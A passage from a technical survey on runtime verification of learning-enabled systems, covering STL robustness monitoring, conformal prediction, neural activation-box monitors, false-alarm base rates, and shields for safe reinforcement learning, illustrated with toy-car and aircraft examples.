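Adding a deadline lets a monitor detect violations of the request formula, as it did for F(v = 0). G(request → F[0,3] answer) requires an answer within three steps, and its monitor only has to count the steps since the oldest unanswered request. If a request arrives at step 10 and there is still no answer at step 13, the verdict at step 13 is "false". The deadline makes the requirement stricter, since an answer at step 14 is now too late. For most physical systems this is probably closer to what people wanted, since an emergency brake, for example, has to engage in time to be useful.

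Another fix is to change the logic. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* gives formulas extra truth values, so that the monitor for "s happens infinitely often" can at least report whether s has happened once. This makes every formula from the experiments of Bauer and colleagues monitorable, but some other formulas stop being monitorable.

### Online monitoring of STL

With STL, the monitor can report a margin, called the robustness value, as well as a verdict. This value depends on the future, so an online monitor keeps an interval of values that are still possible. Each predicate has a known value at past times and can have any value, or any physically possible value, at future times. The monitor computes the interval by applying the definition of the robustness value to the lower ends and the upper ends separately, except that "not" also swaps the two ends.

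The table shows the toy car's first trace monitored against the specification G[0,5](d ≥ 1). The last column uses the fact that the car can change its speed by at most 1 per step.

| Step | Gap | Speed | Interval from observations alone | Interval with the car's dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | −∞ to 11 | −19 to 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | −∞ to 8 | −14 to 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | −∞ to 5 | −10 to 2 |
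| 3 | 4 | 2 | −∞ to 3 | −4 to 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −∞ to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At step 2, for example, the car could speed up to 4, then 5, then 6 and end at a gap of −9, so the lower end of the interval is −10. If it brakes at once, it stops at a gap of 3, so the upper end is 2. The verdict is "true" once the whole interval is positive and "false" once the whole interval is negative.

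A monitor that uses the dynamics can detect a violation before it happens. If the car starts at speed 4, it reaches a gap of 4 at step 2, still at speed 4. Full braking from there leads to gaps of 1, −1 and −2, so the upper end is −3 and the monitor outputs "false" two steps before the collision. This warning comes too late for the driver to avoid the collision. One step earlier, at a gap of 8, full braking would have stopped the car at a gap of 2, but the verdict was still inconclusive.

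This problem affects every monitor that waits for certainty. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) addresses it with a program that recommends the best next actions at every step instead of raising an alarm. Another approach is to predict the rest of the run and accept some chance of error.

### Predictive monitoring with conformal prediction

A learned predictor can extend an unfinished trace, but its predictions may be wrong. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, measure how wrong they tend to be and subtract a matching safety margin. Their direct method works as follows:

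1. Record many complete runs. Use some to train a predictor of future states and set the others aside for calibration.
2. Cut each calibration run at time t and let the predictor fill in the rest.
3. Compute the robustness value of the predicted run and subtract the value of the actual run. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the errors. With K calibration runs and an allowed error probability δ, let C be the error in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
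5. On the live system, predict the rest of the run at time t and declare it safe only if the predicted robustness value exceeds C.

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 1.5, a predicted value of 2 is enough to declare the run safe, but a predicted value of 1 is not.

The new run also has an error, which is still unknown. If all 100 runs come from the same source, this error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is at most C with probability at least 95%. When it is, a predicted value above C means that the actual value is positive. The argument holds however the predictor works, but a bad predictor makes C larger, and the monitor then rarely declares anything safe.

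It requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent runs from one distribution meet this requirement, but a set that combines runs from last summer with a run from this winter probably doesn't.

The 95% is also an average over draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. For any particular set of 99 calibration runs, the true figure may be about two percentage points higher or lower. A larger problem is that the average can hide large errors in a subgroup. If 5% of trips take place in snow, the errors could exceed C on every snowy trip and the guarantee would still hold.

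The guarantee is that at most 5% of all runs are declared safe and then fail. This doesn't mean that 95% of the runs declared safe are safe. If the monitor declares only one run in ten safe, up to half of those could fail without breaking the 5% limit. The guarantee also applies only to one check at a fixed time. A monitor that repeats the check ten times during a trip could make an error on up to half of all trips, unless δ is smaller for each check.

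Lindemann and colleagues tried the method in simulation with δ = 0.05. The first experiment used 5,680 calibration runs and required that an F-16 not drop below 750 metres within the next two seconds. In the other experiments, two neural-network controllers steer a car through a long left turn, with 200 calibration runs each. One controller imitates a driver, and the other uses a safety function learned from expert demonstrations. The car must stay within 2.25 of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. Whenever it deviates by 1.25 or more, it must also get back below 1.25 within five seconds and stay there for another five. Each row below covers 100 test runs.

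| System and requirement | Error at most C | Declared safe but failed |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, lane limit | 95 | 1 |
| Safety-function controller, lane limit | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, recovery | 98 | 1 |
| Safety-function controller, recovery | 92 | 2 |

The first column should be around 95, and 92 is within the variation expected from 100 tests. The zero in the second column is encouraging, but a monitor that never declared a run safe would also score zero.

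A second, indirect method puts a margin around each predicted state and takes the worst robustness value within those margins. It shows which part of the formula is at risk and when, and this would help a planner choose another route. But it divides δ by the number of predicted steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, this leaves 0.00025 per step, so C is finite only with at least 3,999 calibration runs. The car had only 200 runs per controller, so the researchers could use only the direct method for it.

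### Calibration under distribution shift

Engineers often calibrate in a simulator and deploy on a road, so the runs are not exchangeable. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to cases where the difference between the two distributions can be bounded. One measure it uses is the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If the error is at most C with probability 0.97 in the simulator and ε is 0.02, then on the road the error is at most C with probability at least 0.95.

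The correction is therefore to calibrate for a higher coverage level. With 99 runs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, C becomes the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. At ε = 0.04, it is the 99th, which is the largest. For larger ε, a finite C requires more runs, and once ε reaches δ, no number of runs is enough.

The first test used an artificial F-16 example, made by adding random noise to the altitude in one recorded flight. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. The researchers estimated ε at 0.142 and set δ to 0.2. With 2,000 calibration runs, the corrected method uses the 1,885th smallest error and the original method uses the 1,601st. In 50 repetitions, the direct method reached the intended 80% coverage only with the correction. The indirect methods reached it even without the correction because they were already more conservative than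 necessary.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to carry a box to a target, show it to a human inspector on the way and move slowly near the inspector. The shift moved the range of starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions, a much smaller change than most differences between a simulator and a real street. For the direct method, the estimated ε was 0.051. That is manageable at the study's δ of 0.2, but it would rule out any finite C at the δ of 0.05 used in the earlier experiments.

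It is also unclear how to obtain ε in practice. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs of each kind for the arm and 1,000 for the aircraft, but anyone with 800 runs from the real system could calibrate on those directly. The researchers present the estimate as a way to validate the method and otherwise suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter, in which case the guarantee depends on someone's judgement. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same kind of bound to specifications that cover relations in space as well as time, and it also needs a limit on the shift.

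### Monitoring a learner during training

A system that keeps learning after deployment changes the distribution of its runs, so earlier results may stop applying. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho monitor the learning process itself in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023). In their fictional example, a learner assigns a police car to one of three districts for each of six hourly shifts per night. The learner's reward depends on the severity of the crimes the patrol finds.

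The first monitor checks how well the learner has explored its environment. It records every transition, uses these records to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, and computes the value of the current policy, which is the expected total reward with later rewards counting for less. It also estimates the bias and standard deviation of this value due to limited data. The property holds when, in every state, the estimated bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation is below 2%. The verdict is "unverified" until the learner has tried each of the three actions in each of the 18 states.

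The second monitor compares the current policy with an estimate of the best one. In the example, the lower confidence limit on the ratio of their values must be at least 50% and the upper limit at least 70%. The third monitor predicts how long the learner will need to evaluate a policy after the rewards change. With the example's settings, each update shrinks the remaining error by a factor of 0.625, so about ten updates reduce it from its largest possible value of 6 to 0.05. If each state comes up once a night, that takes about 60 transitions. The monitor estimated 62, but the learner needed only about 30.

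These monitors work only for small, finite MDPs, and the first two also need the learner's policy or an estimate of it. They relate to safety only if the reward does. For example, if the toy car's reward is its speed, a policy that drives into the obstacle could satisfy all three properties.

### When the events come from a perception component

So far the monitor has received the true gap, speed or altitude. In a car or aircraft that relies on a camera, a neural network may estimate these values, and the monitor then checks the specification against the estimates.

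When VerifAI tested TaxiNet, the simulator supplied the aircraft's true position, so the monitor could detect that the network had steered the aircraft more than 2.5 metres off the centreline. On a real runway, a monitor that reads only the network's estimate can't detect this. If the aircraft is 3 metres off and the network estimates 1 metre, the monitor reports no violation and the controller gets no signal to correct the course, because both use the same wrong estimate.

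A detector that reports nonexistent obstacles causes false alarms. Suppose it processes 30 frames per second and makes this error in one frame out of 10,000. A monitor for "always at least two metres from every object" will raise a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. Since "false" is a final verdict, one bad frame determines the verdict for the whole run. Requiring the violation to last for three frames filters out isolated errors, but delays every genuine alarm by up to a tenth of a second, in which a car at motorway speed travels 3 metres. It also does little to prevent false alarms from persistent errors, which are common because consecutive frames look similar.

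A partial remedy is to add a verdict for cases the sensors cannot resolve. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds a third automaton for continuations that leave the formula undefined, which raises the number of verdicts to six. If a camera can't distinguish pedestrians from posts at dusk, the monitor could return "undefined" instead of "true" for "the car yields to every pedestrian". This helps with sensor limits the designers know about, but not when a detector confidently misclassifies a pedestrian as a post.

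A monitor can also check whether the perception output is plausible in itself. Pedestrians don't vanish in the middle of the road, so the monitor can require that any pedestrian detected with high confidence, away from the edge of the image, also appear in the next frame. Plain LTL is awkward for this because its basic statements are fixed in advance, while the number of detected objects changes from frame to frame. A logic for perception output needs variables that range over the objects in a frame, functions for their class, confidence and position, and a way to refer to the same object at a later time. In words, the formula is "always, for every object x, if x is a pedestrian with confidence above 0.8 and is not near the edge, then the next frame contains a pedestrian with the same identity". The identity usually comes from a tracking program, which can also make mistakes.

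Like the k-safety tests, a consistency check doesn't need correct labels, and a failure means at least one output is wrong. A detector can pass the check and still be wrong, for example if it misses the same pedestrian in every frame.

Conformal prediction can also account for perception errors if the calibration runs include the true states, which must come from a simulator, a better sensor or human labels. The error in step 3 becomes the robustness value computed from the network's output minus the value computed from the true states, and the rest of the method stays the same. The guarantee again holds only on average and for exchangeable runs. If the images at runtime differ from the calibration images, C and the consistency check may not reveal the change. Monitors that read the network's inputs and neuron activations look for such changes directly.

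## Monitoring a network's inputs and activations

A temporal monitor needs a specification and reliable readings of the system's state, and a neural network that processes camera images provides neither. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list the errors that a monitor therefore can't detect directly: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, or getting an object's label or size wrong.

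A runtime monitor can check whether an input resembles the network's training data. Each neuron in a network outputs a number, called its activation, and similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in the layers near the output. The monitor records the activations of one layer on the training data, encloses them in a shape, and raises an alarm when a new input's activations fall outside it. "The activations stay inside the shape" is a formal specification in the sense that a program can check it exactly. This specification comes from the data, so nobody has to formally define the objects the network recognizes, such as pedestrians.

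### Boxes around activations

The simplest shape is a box, and building a monitor from boxes takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training data and keep the inputs that it classifies correctly.
2. Choose a layer, usually one near the output, and record its activations separately for each class.
3. For each class, find the smallest and largest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
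4. When the live network predicts a class, check the new activations against that class's box. If any neuron is outside its range, raise an alarm.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, and six correctly classified images of stop signs give the activations (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (7, 6), (8, 6) and (8, 7). The first neuron ranges from 1 to 8 and the second from 1 to 7, so the box is [1, 8] × [1, 7]. Most of this box is empty because the images form two groups, perhaps photographs taken by day and by night. A clustering algorithm can separate the groups, which gives two much smaller boxes, [1, 2] × [1, 2] and [7, 8] × [6, 7]. At the extreme, each image gets its own box, a single point.

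The table shows the verdicts on five new images, all of which the network labels "stop sign".

| New image | Activations | Label | One box | Two boxes | Six boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign by day | (1.5, 1.5) | right | accept | accept | alarm |
| Faded stop sign at night | (6.5, 6) | right | accept | alarm | alarm |
| Red advertisement | (4.5, 4) | wrong | accept | alarm | alarm |
| Red balloon | (2, 1.5) | wrong | accept | accept | alarm |
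| Handbag | (12, 3) | wrong | alarm | alarm | alarm |

The single box misses two of the three errors but raises no false alarms. Two boxes miss one error and raise one false alarm. Six boxes catch every error but also raise an alarm on both real signs, and would do so on almost any new image.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure how fine a set of boxes is. They divide each side of the large box into as many intervals as there are training inputs, then compute the coverage, which is the share of the resulting grid cells that the small boxes touch. In their example with five inputs, two small boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells, so the coverage is 28%.

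They also build boxes around the training inputs that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an input that lies only in a "correct" box, returns "uncertain" if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else. Suppose two training images that the network wrongly labelled as stop signs gave (4, 4) and (5, 4). The advertisement at (4.5, 4) lies between them, so the monitor with one large box now returns "uncertain" instead of accepting it. Frequent "uncertain" verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that correctly and wrongly classified inputs produce similar values at that layer.

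### Other versions of the monitor

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling introduced the clustered boxes in *Outside the Box* (2019). A year earlier, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka had proposed a cruder monitor that records only whether each neuron is on (1) or off (0). A neuron counts as on if its activation exceeds a threshold, often 0. The monitor stores every pattern that the layer produced on the training data. If a layer of four neurons produced only 1100 and 1101, 1001 raises an alarm. A monitor that allows one difference would accept 1001, because it differs from 1101 only in the second position.

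On-off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron responds. With a threshold of 0, all five images in the table have the pattern 11, so the monitor would accept even the handbag. An extension uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of activation. The original method stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that makes each lookup fast. However, according to Wu and colleagues, building the diagram can use up 8 GB of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. A 2023 version stores the patterns in a plain table and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

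Boxes have a different problem with large layers, because a single neuron outside its range raises an alarm. If each of 100 neurons independently leaves its range on 0.1% of normal inputs, about 9.5% of normal inputs raise an alarm. Cheng and colleagues describe a variant that raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons are out of range. With a limit of two, the false-alarm rate in this example falls to about 0.02%, though real neurons are rarely independent.

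Small changes to an image can also push its activations just outside a box, as happened with the faded sign. The bounding methods that verifiers use can prevent this. For every training image, they compute how far each neuron's activation could move if the image changed by at most ε, and the boxes then enclose these ranges instead of the recorded values. No image within ε of a training image can then raise an alarm. Chih-Hong Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2021) builds this kind of guarantee into the monitor. If the activations in the stop-sign example can move by 0.5 in either direction, the two boxes grow to [0.5, 2.5] × [0.5, 2.5] and [6.5, 8.5] × [5.5, 7.5], and the faded sign passes. However, larger boxes can let more errors through, and the guarantee covers only images close to the training images.

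Boxes can also help with proofs. Verifying a whole network that processes camera images is usually infeasible, but verifying only its last few layers, for all activations in a box, is much easier. Suppose the network steers a car, and its output is the first activation minus the second. Over the large box, the output lies between 1 − 7 = −6 and 8 − 1 = 7. Over the two small boxes, it lies between −1 and 2. The proof covers every input whose activations are in the boxes, and the monitor checks at run time whether the current input is one of them. If the monitor raises an alarm, the proof doesn't apply to that input.

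### What the monitor detects

Without such a proof, an alarm means only that the activations lie outside the region recorded for the predicted class, and "accept" means only that they lie inside it. The output may still be right after an alarm, as it was for the faded sign, or wrong after an "accept", as it was for the balloon. The monitor uses difference from the training data as a surrogate for error, and how well the two match depends on the network and the inputs it receives.

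Wu and colleagues tested their monitors on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 99.24% accuracy on the MNIST test images. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve clustering settings. The test inputs were 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, which the network can only mislabel as digits.

At the output layer, the monitors raised very few false alarms but missed a great many unusual inputs. Smaller boxes greatly reduced the misses, and in most cases false alarms increased only at the finest settings. For four of the ten digits, the setting made no difference. The output layer was the best layer to monitor in this network, but in a network trained on the clothing pictures, the fourth layer from the end was usually better. The researchers know of no rule that predicts the best layer.

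The baseline method, by Henzinger and co-authors, uses one clustering setting for all classes. Choosing a setting for each digit always gave a higher F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of unusual inputs that the monitor catches. This is weak evidence for the new method, because its choices include using the same setting for every class. If one picks and scores the settings on the same data, having more choices can't lower the best score.

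The choice of test inputs limits the results more seriously. A network with 99.24% accuracy misclassifies only 76 of the 10,000 digits, so clothing made up over 99% of the inputs that the monitors should have caught. The experiment therefore shows how well a box separates clothing from digits, but very little about whether it would flag a 4 that the network classifies as a 9. Cheng and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own tutorial, which also uses Fashion-MNIST as its only source of unusual inputs.

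### Comparison with statistical detectors

Most machine-learning researchers approach the same problem with a statistical out-of-distribution detector, which computes a score for each input and rejects inputs whose score is on the wrong side of a cutoff. The easiest score to get is the network's own confidence, which a classifier usually computes with a final softmax function that exponentiates the output for each class and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities. This confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. When Cheng and colleagues showed a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, it assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

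The detector ODIN makes the confidence more informative by dividing all the scores by a constant T before the softmax. Suppose a clear digit gets scores of 12, 2 and 1 for three classes, and a picture of a shoe gets 5, 2 and 2. Without the division, the highest softmax values are above 0.999 and about 0.91. With T = 3, they become 0.94 and 0.58, so a cutoff of 0.6 separates the two images. In the tutorial's experiment, this T and cutoff filtered out a large part of the clothing images without hurting performance on digits. ODIN also changes each input slightly in the direction that raises the top score, which tends to raise it more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

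Other detectors use the activations, as box monitors do. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the average, accounting for which neurons rise and fall together. In the stop-sign example the two neurons rise together, so (8, 1) is an unusual combination even though each value is within its range. The large box accepts it, but the two small boxes reject it, and a Mahalanobis detector would too.

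Such detectors typically assume that activations follow a bell curve, for which 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 89% do, so a cutoff at three standard deviations could reject up to 11% of normal inputs. A box needs no such assumption and never raises an alarm on the data it was built from. Because the box must contain all of that data, a single outlier image at (20, 1) would stretch the stop-sign box to [1, 20] × [1, 7], while a statistical detector would barely change.

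There is less evidence on which kind detects more. Wu and colleagues did not test their boxes against statistical detectors. Cheng and colleagues report that the 2023 version of on-off patterns achieved state-of-the-art results against other detectors, so the simplest formal record can at least compete. A box monitor's basis in formal methods is not enough reason to choose it, because its guarantee concerns the training data. Neither approach guarantees what share of future errors it will catch.

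### The base-rate problem

Even a good detection rate can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, relate a classifier's error rate to a standard reliability measure, the probability that a system fails on a randomly drawn input. Suppose this probability is 1 in 10,000, and a monitor raises an alarm on 95% of wrong outputs and 1% of correct ones. A million inputs then give the following counts:

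| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct output | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) flag real errors. With a camera running at 30 frames per second, this monitor raises a false alarm about every three seconds.

If p is the error probability, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). The same monitor looks excellent on a benchmark where half of the inputs are unusual, because 99% of its alarms are real when p = 0.5. It also looks better on a less accurate network, since about half of its alarms are real if the network is wrong once in 100 inputs. If the network is wrong once in 10,000 inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

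If consecutive frames were independent, waiting for two alarms in a row would achieve this, and 47% of the alarms would then be real. But consecutive frames are similar, which probably removes much of the benefit, as with the temporal monitor's false alarms.

The monitor can still be useful, because the table shows an error rate of about 1 in 198,000 among the inputs it accepts, twenty times lower than without the monitor. That is worthwhile if the system can easily hand 1% of its inputs to a person or a slower backup, but not if every alarm makes a car brake. The assumed 95% detection rate is also optimistic for errors like the balloon, whose activations look normal.

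Counting alarms over a longer period can also show that the inputs have changed, even when no single alarm is strong evidence of an error. On 100,000 independent, familiar inputs, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 1,000 alarms, and chance rarely moves this number by more than 100. If the monitor raises 1,500, the inputs have almost certainly changed.

### Monitoring in practice

Companies often monitor for data drift, a shift in the distribution of a model's inputs. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and found that data drift and model performance were among the most commonly monitored properties. A common test for drift uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For one input variable, this is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the share of training values below the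 threshold and the share of recent values below it. Such a test can reveal that this month's loan applicants earn less than last year's, but it can't identify an individual applicant the model has misjudged. The shift may also have no effect on the model's accuracy.

There is little evidence that these systems work in practice. Only about 13% of the publications evaluated their work in an industrial setting. Another 53% used laboratory experiments, simulations or similar studies, and 24% had no evaluation beyond a small example. The review excluded papers that only propose a new drift or out-of-distribution detector, and all work on monitoring large language models, so these figures describe broader monitoring systems and guidelines.

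Several of the reviewed systems need engineers to set the alarm thresholds by hand. This matters because, as the base-rate calculation shows, a small change in the false-alarm rate can decide whether the alarms are worth reading. Staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Naveed and colleagues recommend research on choosing thresholds automatically, with alert fatigue as one of the drawbacks to balance. Their table of goals lists only one of the 136 publications as aiming to prevent alert fatigue.

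Monitors also need testing. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggest testing them on artificially altered data, for example by checking whether a monitor flags images with added noise. This is much easier than checking the network on every plausible input, but it tests only whether the monitor notices unusual data, not how often such data lead to wrong outputs. They find that suitable test cases are scarce for properties such as fairness and the quality of explanations.

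Their worked example is a system that helps doctors diagnose heart disease from heart traces, ultrasound images and patient records. Each source of data has its own monitor, and if an input looks unlike the training data, the system leaves the diagnosis to a clinician. A false alarm then leads only to an ordinary consultation, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would be tolerable. The researchers have not tested the design. It would also be harder to apply to a car in moving traffic, which has no equivalent expert to take over.

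## Enforcement in control and reinforcement learning

If no person can take over after an alarm, a program has to correct the system. An enforcer is a monitor that also changes, blocks or replaces actions so that the specification holds. It has to act earlier than a monitor that only reports. When the toy car approached the obstacle at speed 4, the monitor's verdict came one step too late for braking to prevent the collision.

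### What an enforcer can guarantee

Research on enforcement began in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that enforcers that follow a program step by step and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. Every violation of a safety property shows in a finite prefix of the program's execution, so the enforcer can halt the program just before the step that would complete such a prefix. No single step violates "every request is eventually answered", and halting the program while a request is waiting would ensure that the request is never answered.

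Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and Walker later studied enforcers that can also suppress or insert actions, which lets them enforce more policies. Suppose a program must log every payment, and it always pays before it writes the log entry. Halting it after the payment leaves the payment unlogged, and halting it before prevents it from ever paying. An enforcer that can suppress actions holds the payment back until the program writes the entry, then releases both.

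Halting or delaying a program is usually harmless, but a car keeps moving when its software does nothing. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that traditional enforcers intervene only when the trace is about to violate the specification, which may be too late for a learning system. Suppose an enforcer blocks only actions that would immediately bring the toy car's gap below 1. At speed 4 and gap 4, it permits braking, which leads to speed 3 and gap 1. From there, all three actions end in a collision. To intervene in time, the enforcer needs a model of what can happen next.

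### Computing a shield

A shield is an enforcer computed from such a model and a specification, and it sits between a learned policy and its environment. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard construction:

1. Model the environment with finitely many states, and keep only the variables that matter for safety. A model of a delivery drone can leave out the temperature and the delivery address.
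2. Translate the specification into an automaton and combine it with the model, so that every violation becomes a visit to an unsafe state. For G(d ≥ 1), the unsafe states are those with a gap below 1.
3. Treat the model as a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and then the environment picks any outcome that the model permits.
4. Mark a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can move to an unsafe or dangerous state. Repeat until no new states qualify.
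5. The states that remain form the winning region. In each of them, allow exactly those actions whose every outcome stays in the region.

When the toy car is at speed 3, the first round of step 4 marks gaps 1 and 2, because even braking brings the car 2 closer. The second round adds gap 3, because braking from there leads to speed 2 and gap 1, which the first round marked. No round marks gap 4. In general, full braking from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2, so a state is safe if d ≥ 1 + v(v − 1)/2.

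The shield allows an action if the resulting state meets this condition. Keeping speed 3 at gap 7 leads to gap 4, which is just enough. The table gives the smallest gap at which the shield allows each action.

| Speed | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 |

The policy "brake if d ≤ 6, otherwise keep the speed" crashes if the car starts at gap 12 and speed 4. With the shield, the car may keep its speed for one step, which takes it to gap 8. The policy would then keep the speed again, but at this speed the shield allows that only at gaps of 11 or more, so the car brakes. This is the only action the shield changes. After that, the policy brakes by itself, and the car stops at gap 2.

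A fixed obstacle leaves the environment no choices. If the obstacle can roll 1 unit closer twice, at any time, the model also has to track how many of these moves remain, and the thresholds start 2 units higher. If the obstacle can keep rolling forever, no shield exists, and engineers have to weaken the specification or justify a model that limits the obstacle's movement.

Shields should also have minimal interference, meaning that they never change the actions of a policy that satisfies the specification. The construction above achieves this because it blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation. For example, at speed 3 the policy "brake if d ≤ 6" never triggers the shield, because it keeps speed 3 only at gaps of 7 or more, where the shield allows it.

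Shields mostly enforce safety properties. A shield can stop a delivery drone from flying so far off course that it no longer has enough battery to reach its destination, but it can't make the drone deliver its package.

### Acting before or after the learner's choice

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. The learning algorithm must accept such a list, and there are versions of widely used algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), that do. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it isn't allowed, so it works with any algorithm. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, the allowed action most similar to the original, or the learner's second choice.

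Replacing actions can disrupt learning. Suppose the car is at speed 3 and gap 8, the learner chooses to accelerate, and the post-shield keeps the speed constant instead. The car stays safe and earns its reward, but if the algorithm credits this reward to "accelerate", it reinforces an action that would have led to a crash. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. A policy trained with a shield may still rely on it to brake, and the safety guarantee holds only while the shield is in place.

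### Probabilistic shields

On the wet road, the brakes fail one time in ten. The two-player game leaves out this probability, so the environment can make the brakes fail every time. Every state with a positive speed is then dangerous, so the shield never lets the car start moving.

A probabilistic shield instead computes each action's risk, the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold ε. The calculation often covers only the next h steps, because over unlimited time even a very rare failure will eventually happen.

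At speed 1 and gap d, a braking car hits the obstacle only if the brakes fail d times in a row, so the risk of braking is 0.1^d. With ε = 0.05, the shield allows the car to brake at gap 2 or more (risk 0.01 at gap 2), keep its speed at gap 3 or more (0.01 at gap 3) and accelerate at gap 6 or more (about 0.02 at gap 6). At gap 1, even braking has a risk of 0.1, so every action exceeds ε. TempestPy, a tool from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), then allows only braking, the least risky action.

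The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes four decisions in a row. Each time, action A is safe and action B fails with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1. The shield allows B at every step, because the agent could still choose A from then on. But if the agent chooses B all four times, it fails with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. TempestPy's thresholds have the same limitation unless they are set to zero.

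Keeping track of the risks already taken and blocking B after its first use works in this example, but not in every MDP. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

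The proof needs only one coin toss, which sends a car down a left or a right road. Each road has a safe lane and a lane that always ends in a crash, and the total risk of a crash may be at most 0.5. A policy can therefore choose the deadly lane on either road, but not on both, because it would then always crash. When the car is on one road, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done on the other. A shield that allows the deadly lane on both roads permits the policy that always crashes, while a shield that blocks it on either road changes a policy that was within the limit.

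The shield therefore has to make an assumption about behaviour on the paths not taken. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on those paths, so it never blocks a safe policy but can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the least safe behaviour, so it always stays within the limit, but it was overly conservative in their experiments.

They also construct shields that fix the allowed choices in advance, for example by permitting the deadly lane only on the left. The construction starts from a classical shield, goes through a log of the agent's past choices, and adds each one to the allowed set only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. An online version builds the set while the agent is running, but updates it only between episodes. If it updated the set at every step, it could permit the deadly lane on the left in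 one run and on the right in another, and the total risk would be 1.

The table shows results for agents that pursue reward and disregard safety, with a risk limit of 20%. The per-step shield limits how much any single choice may raise the risk.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical: choices allowed | Per-step: risk | Per-step: choices allowed | Built from logs: risk | Built from logs: choices allowed |
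|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% | 73.5% | 12.5% | 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 100% | 9.7% | 90.8% |
| Drone, smaller grid | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Drone, larger grid | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 91.5% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

The classical shield reduces the risk to zero in all four tasks, but in the corridor it blocks 98% of the choices of an agent that was already within the risk limit. The per-step shield blocks nothing in two tasks, and the risk exceeds the limit in both. On the larger drone grid, the per-step shield does better than the shield built from logs, though this was not guaranteed beforehand. The online version comes fairly close to the one built from logs, allowing between 54% and 94% of choices. Running these shields takes little compute. Even the slowest answered about 700 queries per second,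 and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

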